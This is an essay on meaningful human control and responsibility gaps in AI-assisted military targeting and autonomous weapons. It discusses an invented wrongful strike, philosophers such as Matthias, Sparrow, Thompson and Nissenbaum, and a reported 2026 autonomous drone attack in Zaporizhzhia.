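### Tracking and tracing

A signature approving a strike does not guarantee what is usually called "meaningful human control", which campaigners and diplomats have proposed writing into a treaty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define the term in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They point out that someone can be "in the loop" and only press a button whenever a light comes on. Even a person who influences the outcome can fail to understand what the system can do. They propose two conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

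Tracking requires the whole system, including its operators, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. It must do so in situations that might have arisen as well as in the one that did. For example, a system that meets this requirement would detect children if they were in a building, and would hold back if their presence were a reason not to attack.

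A system can give right answers without tracking the right thing. In one example, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It seemed to do well, but researchers realised that it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The program in the invented strike similarly responds to a phone's history rather than to what the phone's current owner does. It also fails to track military advantage, because the limit of 5 deaths stays the same whether the target is a senior commander or a cook.

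No system responds correctly to reasons every time, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone has to set a reasonable level of reliability, which is another moral threshold. Those reasons could also be a designer's or a legislator's rather than the approving officer's. Control is necessary for acceptable use but doesn't guarantee it, because a system that tracked those reasons perfectly might still serve a bad policy.

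Tracing requires that people can trace what the system does back to at least one person who designs or uses it. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study about doctors and decision-support software, quotes the requirement that this person have "a proper moral understanding". They have to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its effects.

An army can fail this test even if it employs plenty of knowledgeable people. Suppose the engineer knows that a quarter of the names are wrong but considers the deaths the general's responsibility. The general accepts that responsibility but believes the list is almost perfect. The army then has nobody who both knows how often the list is wrong and accepts responsibility for the deaths.

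A person may be responsible for harm because of something he did long before it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he decided to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same idea to a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before flying, he should check, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. An officer who joins a targeting team has a similar duty to ask whether its procedures will let him recognise a wrong target and stop the strike.

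On this account, control doesn't always require someone to approve each attack just before it happens. Some writers, including Asaro, insist on such approval, while others think careful planning under existing NATO targeting procedures can be enough. The captain who sends an autonomous torpedo into waters that only enemy submarines use might meet both conditions before launching it. An officer might approve every name on a bad list without meeting either condition.

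### Whether speed and scale rule this out

One objection is that no army could meet these conditions and still get what it wants from the technology. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that involving a person guarantees little if the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that people use artificial intelligence to help because getting a complete picture takes a long time. On this view, an army that checks every target properly loses the time the machine was meant to save.

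According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used a targeting program, the Maven Smart System, to match the performance of a unit of more than two thousand from the 2003 Iraq war. Some of that reduction may come from cutting work that needed no judgment, such as copying coordinates between screens. If the rest comes from checks that nobody makes any more, the army has also lost some of its judgment.

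The strength of the objection depends on how long a proper check takes. The Gospel reportedly produced 100 targets in one day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take just under 17 hours, about a day's work for two officers. At five hours each, it would take 500 hours, a day's work for more than 60 officers. An army might find it hard to recruit that many people with the right language skills and training, but it would not be impossible.

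Speed is a harder problem than numbers when a missile is seconds away from a ship, because nobody can usefully review the decision to fire. People can still choose beforehand where to switch on the ship's defensive gun, what it may fire at and how well it must perform in tests. If they can't make those choices responsibly, for instance because airliners use the same airspace, they can leave the automatic mode off.

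The same reply applies to target lists. If an army can properly review 50 targets a day, it can limit itself to 50, however many the program generates. It can also restrict the program to kinds of target that officers can check, and extend its use as testing and training improve. An army can therefore meet the conditions unless it insists on approving targets faster than it can judge them.

Under such a limit, some of the fighters whom the army doesn't attack in time will kill people, and an enemy may not adopt the same limit. A commander has to weigh those deaths against the deaths from hurried mistakes, and in some emergencies a quick and poorly informed decision may be the best available. The invented strike was not obviously such an emergency, because the target was a suspected junior fighter at home with his neighbours around him, and the file contained no sign that he was about to attack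 anyone.

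## Finding who is to blame for one wrongful death

The officer who approved the strike in the invented case did so without judging for himself whether the killing was right. In work on crumple zones, Elish warns against blaming him just because he is the easiest person to find. But the man with the second-hand phone is dead, and if the officer isn't to blame, perhaps the engineer who built the scoring program is, or the general who set the threshold. Some philosophers think that when a machine has made part of the choice, there may be nobody to blame.

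### Matthias on machines that learn

Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, traces this worry to a paper that Andreas Matthias published in 2004. When an ordinary machine hurts someone, we look for a designer who made a mistake or an owner who misused it, because between them they determine how it operates. Matthias thought that this stops working once a machine can learn from its own experience. His argument goes roughly like this:

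1. People deserve blame for what a machine does only if they could predict and control its behaviour.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict what it will do after it has learned.
3. Without that prediction they don't control it either.
4. So neither of them deserves blame for the harm it does, and there is nobody else to blame.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) mentions AIBO, a robot dog launched by Sony in 1999 that could adapt its programmed walk to the shape of its owner's house. If one of these dogs learned a faster walk and knocked over a toddler, no engineer would have written those movements, and the owner would only have switched the dog on. Matthias thought society had to choose between giving up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, and accepting some harms for which nobody is responsible.

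In a responsibility gap, even a detective who knew everything would find nobody to blame. An unsolved case is different because somebody is to blame, even if that person is never identified, as when someone treads in chewing gum and never finds out who dropped it.

Premise 2 covers fewer cases than it seems to. The program in the invented strike doesn't learn after its release, so its makers could have tested the exact version that headquarters used. But a fixed program with billions of numbers can still surprise the people who built it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that gaps can arise with machines that don't learn, and even in large bureaucracies without much technology. Premise 1 is more doubtful, because "predict" could mean foreseeing a particular mistake or just knowing that mistakes of that kind will happen.

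### Sparrow's argument by elimination

Sparrow, whose objections to machine advice came up earlier, applied the worry to weapons in 2007. He imagined an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine has not malfunctioned, and it knows that the soldiers have surrendered. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal, so Sparrow asks who should be held responsible in the pilot's place.

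**The programmers** may have warned the army that the aircraft could do such things, in which case the army accepted the risk. If the machine really makes its own choices, it will make some that nobody programmed. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers for these would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

The commander sent the aircraft into battle but did not pick this target. The more freely the aircraft selects its own targets, the less fair it seems to blame the commander for its selection.

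Sparrow thinks the machine isn't responsible, even though it made the choice, because only something that can be punished can be responsible, and we can't punish a thing that doesn't suffer.

That leaves nobody to blame. Sparrow argues that an army can fight justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, so armies may not use such weapons. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be blamed.

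Comparing the programmers to parents understates their responsibility. Unlike parents, programmers can test what they make in thousands of simulated battles before releasing it, and can withhold it permanently if it does badly. A warning to the army excuses them only if it was honest and someone there could understand it.

Sparrow's argument about the machine is stronger. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* agrees that something can be a fit target for blame only if blame can affect it, but adds that this isn't enough. A dog feels pain, but we don't hold it responsible when its tail knocks over a vase. The same chapter questions whether machines will always lack feeling. In its thought experiment, a scientist replaces a person's cells with microchips over a month, each chip doing exactly what the old cell did, and it is hard to say when the person would stop feeling pain. This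 may one day matter for robots, but nobody thinks it applies to a program that scores phone records.

Most of Sparrow's critics attack the step about the commander. Some say there is no responsibility gap, others that there is one but it isn't new, and others that people can close it.

### Knowing the risk without knowing the victim

A man who drops bricks from a motorway bridge does not know which car he will hit. He is still to blame for the driver's death, because he knew he was putting people in danger and had no good reason to do it.

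The invented army is in a similar position. About 26% of the people on its list are civilians. If headquarters orders strikes on ten people picked at random from the list, the chance that all ten are fighters is about 5%. Nobody can say in advance which of them is the man with the second-hand phone, but it would be strange to call his death unpredictable. Blame therefore seems to require only that a person could foresee the kind of harm and roughly how likely it was. If premise 1 of Matthias's argument requires more than this, it is false.

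Knowing about a risk isn't enough for blame, however. A surgeon may know that one patient in a hundred dies during a certain operation. If the operation was worth the risk, the patient agreed to it and the surgeon did it well, she is not to blame if the patient dies. A commander is to blame if the risk was unreasonable, or if he should have found out how large it was and didn't.

This also changes Sparrow's example. If tests had shown that the aircraft sometimes attacks people who have surrendered, the commander should have kept it on the ground. If nobody had run such tests, whoever put it into service was negligent. We would find nobody to blame only if the tests were thorough and the results excellent, and Sparrow doesn't distinguish that case from the other two.

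Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that the gap argument rests on the false assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. They decide whether, where and when to use it, though they don't steer it. Danaher notes that others have compared machines with trained animals. A police officer chooses to let her dog off the lead in a crowded station, even if she doesn't choose where it bites.

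Many people have this kind of control over a death. The minister who bought the weapon could also have prevented the death by acting differently, and so could the teacher who encouraged the commander to join the army. So control through the choice to deploy can't be enough for blame, which must depend mostly on what each person knew. The captain who sends a torpedo into waters that only enemy submarines use knows a good deal about what it will hit. The general who releases drones over a city for a month knows very little about what they will hit, but that ignorance is hardly an excuse, because it was a reason not to release them.

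It is sometimes unclear what a commander could have known. Bo points out in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that any accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not hold in new circumstances, which arise constantly in war. An officer who relies on a figure from last year's campaign in another region might have a reasonable excuse if nobody told him where the figure came from. But if he knew that nobody had tested the system in the new region, he took a reckless risk with the lives of the people there.

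### Deaths within an agreed tolerance

Some wrongful deaths will happen even if everyone takes reasonable care. Simpson and Müller, who ask whether autonomous weapons distribute the risks of war fairly, would treat these deaths much as we treat deaths from the collapse of a well-built bridge. Society decides how reliable a bridge must be, engineers have to meet that standard, and drivers have to respect the weight limit. If the bridge falls, the engineers or the drivers are usually at fault. But if it falls in a storm so rare that the standard reasonably excluded it, the deaths may be nobody's fault.

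Somebody similarly has to set a tolerable rate of error for a weapon. People are to blame if they set that rate too high, build a weapon that exceeds it, or use the weapon outside the conditions it was built for. If none of these happened, Simpson and Müller would call a wrongful death an accident.

The hard part is deciding what risk is tolerable. People who drive over a bridge benefit from it, so they have some reason to accept a small risk that it will fall. The man with the second-hand phone gained nothing from being on a list. He could not reasonably have accepted a standard that allowed a quarter of the names to be wrong, so Simpson and Müller's test doesn't excuse the invented army.

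Daniel Tigard goes further and argues that even a true accident leaves no responsibility gap. Danaher summarises his argument as a dilemma. If we can trace a harm to a person who deserves blame, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fit target for blame either, then nobody deserves blame and it is a mistake to demand a culprit. Villagers who wanted to hang someone for a failed harvest made the same kind of mistake, and we wouldn't call the lack of a culprit in that case a responsibility gap.

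This seems right about blame, but it overlooks that an army that replaces pilots with machines chooses an arrangement in which there may be nobody to blame for a massacre of prisoners, where previously there would have been someone. Nobody made such a choice about the failed harvest. The change may be a real loss even if the family's demand for a culprit is mistaken. The size of the loss depends on how many massacres occur, and if the machines never kill prisoners, there will be no such deaths to blame anyone for.

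### Whether human error leaves the same gap

Soldiers also kill the wrong people without deserving blame. In a 2023 article defending autonomous weapons, Kevin Jon Heller gave the example of a soldier who attacks a vehicle because he believes it is an enemy tank. If it turns out to be full of civilians, he has committed no war crime, since he lacked the necessary intent. Heller argued that the gap in responsibility machines leave should worry us only if it is larger than the one that already exists, and he expected it to be smaller because machines would misidentify fewer targets.

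The journal that published the article also ran a series of replies, including Bo's in 2025. She accepts that the law already leaves many wrongful deaths without a culprit, but denies that this is inevitable. The law of war crimes is mainly about intended harm, and governments have shown little will to pursue unintended harm. She also suspects that armies use the word "mistake" to hide failures in how they choose targets. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe a strike that kills civilians. The analyst feels that the commander forced him to give an unrealistic estimate, while the commander believes that he acted on good information, so each can believe that someone else was at fault.

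Bo also objects that Heller compares people with machines when armies no longer keep the two apart. Most states intend to combine them, so a single wrongful death may involve a badly labelled training case, an officer who trusted the score and a commander in a hurry. Nobody has good statistics on how often people make targeting errors without machines, so a machine's error rate can't be compared with a firm human figure.

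Heller has the stronger argument about what to compare. If machines and soldiers left equally many deaths without a culprit, the lack of a culprit would be no reason to prefer soldiers. But he hasn't shown that machines would leave fewer, and Bo's point about mixed errors suggests that nobody can currently show whether they would. She is also right that an existing failure to hold people to account is a poor standard. The soldier who attacked the vehicle may not be a criminal but may still deserve moral blame if he had binoculars and didn't use them. The same is true of the invented officer, who spent 40 seconds with the file and honestly believed that the man was a fighter.

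Some of what people fear from machines has also been normal for years. Merel Ekelhof describes how an F-16 pilot attacks a base with satellite-guided bombs. Other people plan the mission and validate the target before take-off. The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the target, enters the coordinates and presses a switch. If the target is wrong, it makes little sense to blame the pilot, but investigators can look for who is to blame among the people who chose it.

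### What would be wrong with a gap

In 2022, Peter Königs asked why responsibility gaps should concern anyone, if they occur. He considered two worries, one about their consequences and one about the rules of just war, and found neither convincing.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci state the worry about consequences well. If designers, operators and regulators can all legitimately avoid blame, they will have less reason to be careful, and victims will be less likely to receive compensation. That is plausible, but blame isn't the only thing that makes people careful. A manufacturer that had to pay a large sum for every wrongful death would have a strong reason to improve its weapons, whether or not anybody there deserved blame.

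Sparrow's requirement that someone be responsible for the deaths in a just war is ambiguous. If it means that every wrongful death must have someone to blame, it would forbid nearly all wars, because armies have always killed people through honest mistakes. If it means that there must be someone whom the victims can ask for reasons, and who has to investigate and put things right, it doesn't forbid autonomous weapons, because a commander who uses one can fill that role.

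A gap might still be bad for the people left behind. In 2016 Danaher argued that increasing use of robots would open a "retribution gap". People who suffer a serious wrong tend to want someone punished, but when a robot causes the harm, there is no suitable candidate. One danger, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also mention, is that they will settle for a scapegoat. A family's anger is evidence of their loss, but it can't make an innocent officer guilty. If the retribution gap justifies anything, it is probably a proper investigation and an explanation of the result, so that people don't have to guess who was to blame.

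Danaher has since defended some responsibility gaps. He thinks that human life is full of tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and even the best decision leaves a moral stain. A doctor with time to save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80, has failed someone whatever she does. She can tell herself that the choice wasn't really tragic, hand it to somebody else, or make it and live with the result. Each option has a drawback. Handing the choice to a colleague, for example, only moves the burden onto the colleague. A machine would carry no such burden, and Danaher argues that we should therefore sometimes let it choose and accept that nobody is responsible for the outcome. He stresses that we should not always do this, and that some machines would make tragic choices worse.

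This argument has some force for hospitals but much less for the invented strike. Killing a man because he bought a fighter's old phone was a mistake of fact, and nobody was torn between two obligations to him. The choice between the lives of four neighbours and a military advantage might count as tragic, but the army, unlike the doctor, can usually refuse to act without anybody dying at once. Relieving an officer of the burden benefits him, but it may also remove what made him hesitate, which could harm the people in the house.

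### The four gaps

Many proposals for closing the gap deal with only part of it. Dan Saxon has suggested that a drone's recording system might even make it easier to establish individual criminal responsibility. A recording of the invented strike would show that the score of 83 came from the phone's history. That would explain what caused the death, but investigators would still have to decide whether anyone should have acted differently. Compensation is also incomplete, because an army can pay a family without finding out what happened.

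Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain this by distinguishing four gaps, of which Matthias had described only one. The last column applies their definitions to the invented strike:

| Gap | What is missing | How it could appear in the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the wrong | Everyone involved has a fair excuse |
| Moral accountability | People able to explain their reasons to others | The officer cannot tell the family why the man scored 83 |
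| Public accountability | Officials able to explain their actions to a public forum | A private company tuned the program, and parliament cannot examine its work |
| Active responsibility | People aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to fulfil it | The engineers regard civilian deaths as the army's business |

A self-driving car illustrates the culpability gap. One company built the car, another its digital systems and perhaps a third its machine learning. Some of the data came from other people's driving, and several public agencies set the standards, regulated the traffic and licensed the driver. After an avoidable crash, each may be able to say truthfully that they could not have predicted it. Machine learning makes this excuse more common, but the excuse doesn't depend on it.

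If a court convicts the hypothetical officer of negligence, and he deserves it, the conviction closes the culpability gap. The family still doesn't know why a program picked their relative, because the officer never knew. Parliament still can't question the company, and the engineers may take the conviction as confirmation that civilian deaths aren't their responsibility.

Or suppose the engineers rebuild the program to show which calls raised the score. The officer can now explain the score to the family, which helps with moral accountability. But the public learns nothing if the explanation stays secret, and explaining the score doesn't settle whether the threshold was reckless.

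Conversely, after a true accident with nobody to blame, an army could still publish a full account, answer questions about it and fix the fault. The family could then get most of what they can reasonably demand. A culpability gap on its own therefore seems less alarming than Matthias and Sparrow made it sound, and it would be a mistake to treat a conviction as the end of the matter.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

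On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line. It hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that no pilot was guiding it. According to Ukrainian officials and drone experts, people had programmed it to fly to that petrol station and then choose its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks.

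The evidence comes mainly from the Ukrainian side. Investigators who examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas. The computer from the fatal attack was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course. They said they could also read code showing what it had been trained to recognise. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The New York Times photographed the computers from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza points out that the Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

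A missing antenna proves little by itself, since the drone could have been following a fixed route. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă”*, a Romanian version of the same report, says that a drone following a fixed route wouldn't need an Nvidia chip. But a drone that steers by comparing the ground with stored images might need one even if its destination were fixed. The claim that the drone chose its own target therefore rests largely on the code, and the published reports give only the Ukrainian account of the code. The claim that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone of this type killing civilians comes from one expert, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

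If the account is right, this weapon was about as autonomous as any known to have killed civilians, yet the culpability gap is very small. The people who launched it could not have foreseen the wall, but they had sent explosives to a petrol station in an inhabited city. Local air defence officials say the Russian tests there have targeted pumps and propane tanks, along with military recruitment centres. Unless this station was serving some military purpose, attacking it broke the rule of distinction, whoever or whatever selected the tank.

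Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended these deaths, given that the operators chose a category of target rather than a particular victim. The question matters for crimes that require intent, but people can be morally to blame for deaths they didn't intend, as the man with the bricks shows. The person who trained the drone to look for propane tanks may be as much to blame as the operators, if he knew what it was for.

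Nvidia told the New York Times that the computer is a consumer product for students, developers and start-ups, and that the company doesn't sell it in Russia, though resellers make it widely available. Nvidia helped cause the deaths but presumably didn't know about this drone. Since such computers have been found in several Russian weapons, the company may now have a duty to check more carefully where they end up.

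The problem in Zaporizhzhia is like the one with the chewing gum. Somebody loaded the images and somebody launched the drone, but the outside world doesn't know their names, and Russia is unlikely to supply them. A better theory of responsibility would not help identify them.

An earlier case involves soldiers rather than civilians. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that in 2024 ten quadcopters flew to an area near Bakhmut, set to destroy whatever they found. According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, the operators had no video feed and could not intervene. There is no recording of the attack. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and Tom's Hardware quotes Kokhanovskyy's tally as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal calls the story significant "if true", and says that it was a single test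 and that Ukraine's rules prohibit full autonomy at the final stage of an attack.

Killing enemy soldiers is normally lawful, so there may have been no wrong to blame anyone for. But if one of the soldiers had been trying to surrender, the people who launched the drones could hardly have called his death unforeseeable, because they had ordered the destruction of everything in the area and had no way to call off the attack.

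### The people behind the invented strike

The invented case gives few facts about what anyone knew, and blame depends heavily on those facts.

**The analysts** who decided what data to collect recorded calls but not second-hand sales. This was an understandable omission if nobody had yet noticed that fighters sell their phones. After the first few deaths of this kind, it would have been careless not to look for a way to detect such sales, or at least to warn the people who used the scores.

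The engineer who built the scoring program had more direct control over its mistakes. Suppose she tested it, found that it wrongly flagged 1% of civilians, and reported that figure to headquarters. The figure would be accurate, but a general might easily take it to mean that 99 of every 100 names were right, when the real number is about 74. If she saw the misunderstanding and said nothing, she shares the blame for what followed. If she explained it clearly and objected to the threshold, she is much less to blame, although she might still be asked why she kept working on the program.

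**The general** who set the threshold and the limit of 5 is the hardest to excuse. He chose how many civilians the list would contain, and he sent bombs to the homes of the people on it. If he knew that a quarter of them were civilians, he was reckless on a large scale. If he didn't know, he should have asked, since few facts matter more to someone drawing up a list of people to kill. His best defence would be that he did ask and his staff deceived him. He can't defend himself by saying that the machine picked this man, because he had adopted a procedure that was bound to pick many men like him.

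The officer had less power and less information. He could not have discovered the mistake in 40 seconds, so it would be unfair to blame him for missing it. It is fairer to blame him for agreeing to approve killings at that speed. He is less to blame if he asked for more time and his superiors refused, or if they assured him that analysts had already checked every name, and more to blame if he had come to treat the files as a queue to clear.

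**The pilot** received coordinates and an order. Much like the nurse with the mislabelled vial, he probably deserves no blame unless something at the scene, such as children playing outside a supposed weapons store, should have made him doubt his instructions.

The fighter who sold the phone also contributed to the death. If he sold it because he thought the army was tracking it, and kept quiet about that, he knowingly passed a deadly risk to a stranger. That would be a serious wrong, but it would not excuse the army for using a list on which so many names were mistaken.

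Several people may therefore be to blame for the death in the invented strike. There would be a real gap only if the army had acted much better. Suppose that only one name in a thousand was wrong, that the general had checked this figure in the region, and that the officer spent ten minutes on the phone's history and found nothing odd. Suppose too that the targets were dangerous enough to justify the remaining risk. A list of 36,700 people would still include about 37 civilians. If the man was one of them, perhaps nobody would deserve blame for his death, but the general would still owe the man's family an account of how it happened.

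## Dividing responsibility among many hands

Several people may share the blame for the death of the man with the second-hand phone, and each can truthfully say that the strike also depended on the others. The analysts only collected records, the engineer only built a program, the general never saw this file, and the officer never saw the phone. If the family accepts all of these answers, they will have to conclude that no individual in the army was responsible for his death, even though the army killed him.

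### Thompson on officials and their excuses

The phrase "problem of many hands" comes from political theory. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, applied it to government decisions that many officials contributed to in different ways. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, adds that philosophers tend to imagine a lone leader agonising over a dilemma, which is not how modern governments work.

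People often blame whoever is at the top, even though leaders have limited control over their subordinates. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, describes a familiar ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility", suffers few consequences, and so cuts short the search for others who were responsible.

If we blame only the organisation, then either all its members are equally to blame, including any who objected, or none of them is. Punishing an organisation also means punishing people, because individuals lose their jobs or pay the fine through their taxes. Thompson accepts that courts should sometimes fine organisations, but he thinks we still need to hold individuals responsible.

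He proposes to judge officials by the ordinary standards for persons, namely whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion, so much of the judgment depends on their excuses.

"If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true in a large organisation. If the officer in the invented strike had refused to work at that speed, headquarters would probably have replaced him. But the same excuse would clear every member of a firing squad, so it can't be enough by itself.

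"I couldn't have known" is a better excuse, though Thompson limits it. A senior official can be responsible without having foreseen which subordinate would fail, or how. Some failures are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. The general, for example, could have expected that analysts would miss things and that officers with 40 seconds per file would approve nearly everything.

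Thompson also recommends describing the harm more narrowly. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers and released nearly 5 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. It may be impossible to find one person who caused the damage, but easier to find the people who neglected a usual safety precaution. The harm in the invented strike could likewise be described as "headquarters sent officers a list on which a quarter of the names were wrong," which points to the general, instead of "seven civilians died," which points to nobody in particular.

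He concedes that even after we have blamed everyone as far as is fair, the harm may seem larger than all their faults put together. This is true, but it also happens when only one person is at fault. A driver who glances at his phone and kills a cyclist may have been no more careless than one who hits a hedge. So a harm that seems larger than the combined faults doesn't show that somebody has escaped blame, because the amount of blame doesn't have to match the size of the harm.

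### Four barriers in computing

In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem to computers and added three further barriers to accountability. Each gives people a ready answer when someone asks them to account for a harm:

| Barrier | The ready answer | In the invented strike |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | "Others did more than I did" | Everyone from the analysts to the pilot can say this |
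| Bugs | "All software has errors" | The engineer treats wrong names as a fact of life |
| The computer as scapegoat | "The computer did it" | The officer points to the score of 83 |
| Ownership without liability | "Our licence excludes such claims" | If a company sold the program, it keeps its rights in the code but accepts no claims for the deaths |

One of her main examples was the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave six patients overdoses that contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists causes including software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and a poor response to accident reports. Any one of these might have been harmless without the others. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to safety, that she tended to ignore them.

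Large programs do contain errors that nobody could reasonably have found, which makes blaming bugs the most tempting answer. But this doesn't excuse an error that ordinary testing would have revealed, just as the aging of all bridges doesn't excuse an engineer who never inspected one. Nor does it apply to the hypothetical strike, where the program did what its makers built it to do.

Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart separate two problems in their book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015). Sometimes outsiders can't find out who did what, and better records would solve this. The harder, moral problem arises when a group can reasonably be held responsible for something although none of its members can. This can happen when the conditions for responsibility are spread among the members. For example, one person may have known about the danger, another may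 have had the power to remove it, and a third may have caused the harm without knowing about the danger or being able to stop it.

Their analysis also covers duties before the event. If nobody in the invented army had the job of asking whether phones change hands, each person may have done his own job properly, and the failure was in how the jobs were divided.

### Five careful steps

Suppose that five people each handle one step of a targeting decision: collecting the data, identifying the man, finding him, estimating the harm to his neighbours and reviewing the file. Each gets the step right 98% of the time. If their errors are independent and nobody corrects anyone else's, the chance that all five steps go right is:

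0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.904

About 96 files in every 1,000 will therefore contain a mistake, although each person makes only 20 mistakes per 1,000 files. On a list of 36,700 names, about 3,500 files would be flawed. To reduce the share of flawed files to 1%, each person would have to be right about 99.8% of the time.

In this example, 96% of the flawed files contain exactly one mistake, so an investigator could usually find the person who made it. But if a careful person can be right at most 98% of the time, that mistake may be nobody's fault. It would be fairer to examine the commander's decision to put five such steps in a row and bomb the resulting addresses. He could have calculated that about one file in ten would be flawed. If he decided that this was acceptable, he is responsible for that decision, even if all five people worked as carefully as they could.

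Real errors are often not independent. One misleading record can fool people at every step. Fewer files then go wrong, but people at later steps are less likely to catch the ones that do. A good reviewer can repair earlier mistakes, and one who caught half of them would leave 48 flawed files per 1,000.

Adding people to a decision doesn't always add checks, because each may assume that another knows better. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, two nearby American warships had correctly identified it as civilian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their captains did not challenge the Vincennes because they thought its advanced Aegis combat system gave its crew information they lacked.

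### A strike that most of the officers oppose

A group can also follow its procedure correctly and still do what most of its members think is wrong. Suppose three officers all agree that a strike is permissible only if the man is a combatant and the harm to his neighbours would not be excessive. They must decide whether each condition is met.

| | Is he a combatant? | Is the harm not excessive? | Is the strike permissible? |
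|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer B | Yes | No | No |
| Officer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the officers vote on each of the first two questions and the army acts on the results, the strike goes ahead, even though two of the three think it is wrong. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Armies seldom vote on targets, but something similar can happen when separate teams review separate questions and a program releases the strike once every team has approved.

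If the officers also vote on a third question, such as whether this is the safest way to attack, the strike can go ahead even though every officer opposes it. This happens when each officer says no to a different question, because each question still gets two yes votes out of three. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that in such a case none of the officers can be held responsible.

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees reply that the officers could have voted strategically. In the table above, Officer B could have stopped the strike by saying that the man was not a combatant. If B could reasonably have been expected to do so, B shares responsibility for the strike.

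An officer who did this would be recording a false statement about the man's identity, and later decisions might rely on it. He might still be right to do it to save four neighbours, but a procedure that can be stopped only by lying is a bad one. He would be easier to blame if he had kept quiet when he could have said openly that the strike was wrong. Whoever designed the procedure with no step for him to give his judgment is also responsible for the result.

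### Why only a single decider avoids both problems

Braham and van Hees then ask whether any procedure could distribute responsibility perfectly. On their account, a person is responsible for a feature of an outcome if she is a capable agent, her act helped cause that feature, and she could have done something less likely to contribute to it. An act counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result. An act can therefore be a cause even if other people's acts would have been enough without it.

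They look for two problems, voids and fragmentation. A void is a feature of an outcome that nobody is responsible for. Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome.

Their example of fragmentation is a hiring committee, but it also applies to targeting. Suppose three officers can choose to bomb the man's house, send soldiers to ambush him on the road or leave him alone. Each votes for a different option, and the chair breaks the tie by choosing the bomb. The officer who wanted an ambush shares responsibility for the man's death, because her vote helped to produce the tie and she could have voted to leave him alone. The officer who voted to leave him alone is responsible only for the fact that no soldiers risked their lives, not for his death. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

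Braham and van Hees prove that when there are at least three possible outcomes, any procedure without a dictator will, for some combination of choices, leave either a void or fragmented responsibility. A dictator here is a person who can force any of the outcomes whatever the others do.

An army could satisfy them by having one commander decide every strike alone. At ten minutes for each of 36,700 names, he would need more than eight months without sleep. The proof assumes that the people deciding know the relevant facts, and this commander would soon lose track of them. He would be fully responsible on paper, but in practice his responsibility would be much like that of the officer with 40 seconds.

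The theorem doesn't show how often voids occur. A procedure might produce one only after a combination of choices that nobody is likely to make. The theorem also counts any grouping of outcomes as a feature, even one with no moral importance, though Braham and van Hees point out that their proof doesn't need all of these groupings.

If they had to choose, they would accept fragmentation to avoid voids. They worry that fragmentation invites disputes over who bears more responsibility, since someone has to compare the importance of different features. Those disputes seem worth accepting in the invented strike. The general can answer for the threshold and the officer for approving files so quickly, and the family is better off with two partial answers than with none.

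### The order in which people decide

In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) study people who act one after another, each knowing what the others have done. The paper uses a stricter test, under which a person is responsible for a harm only if she could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did.

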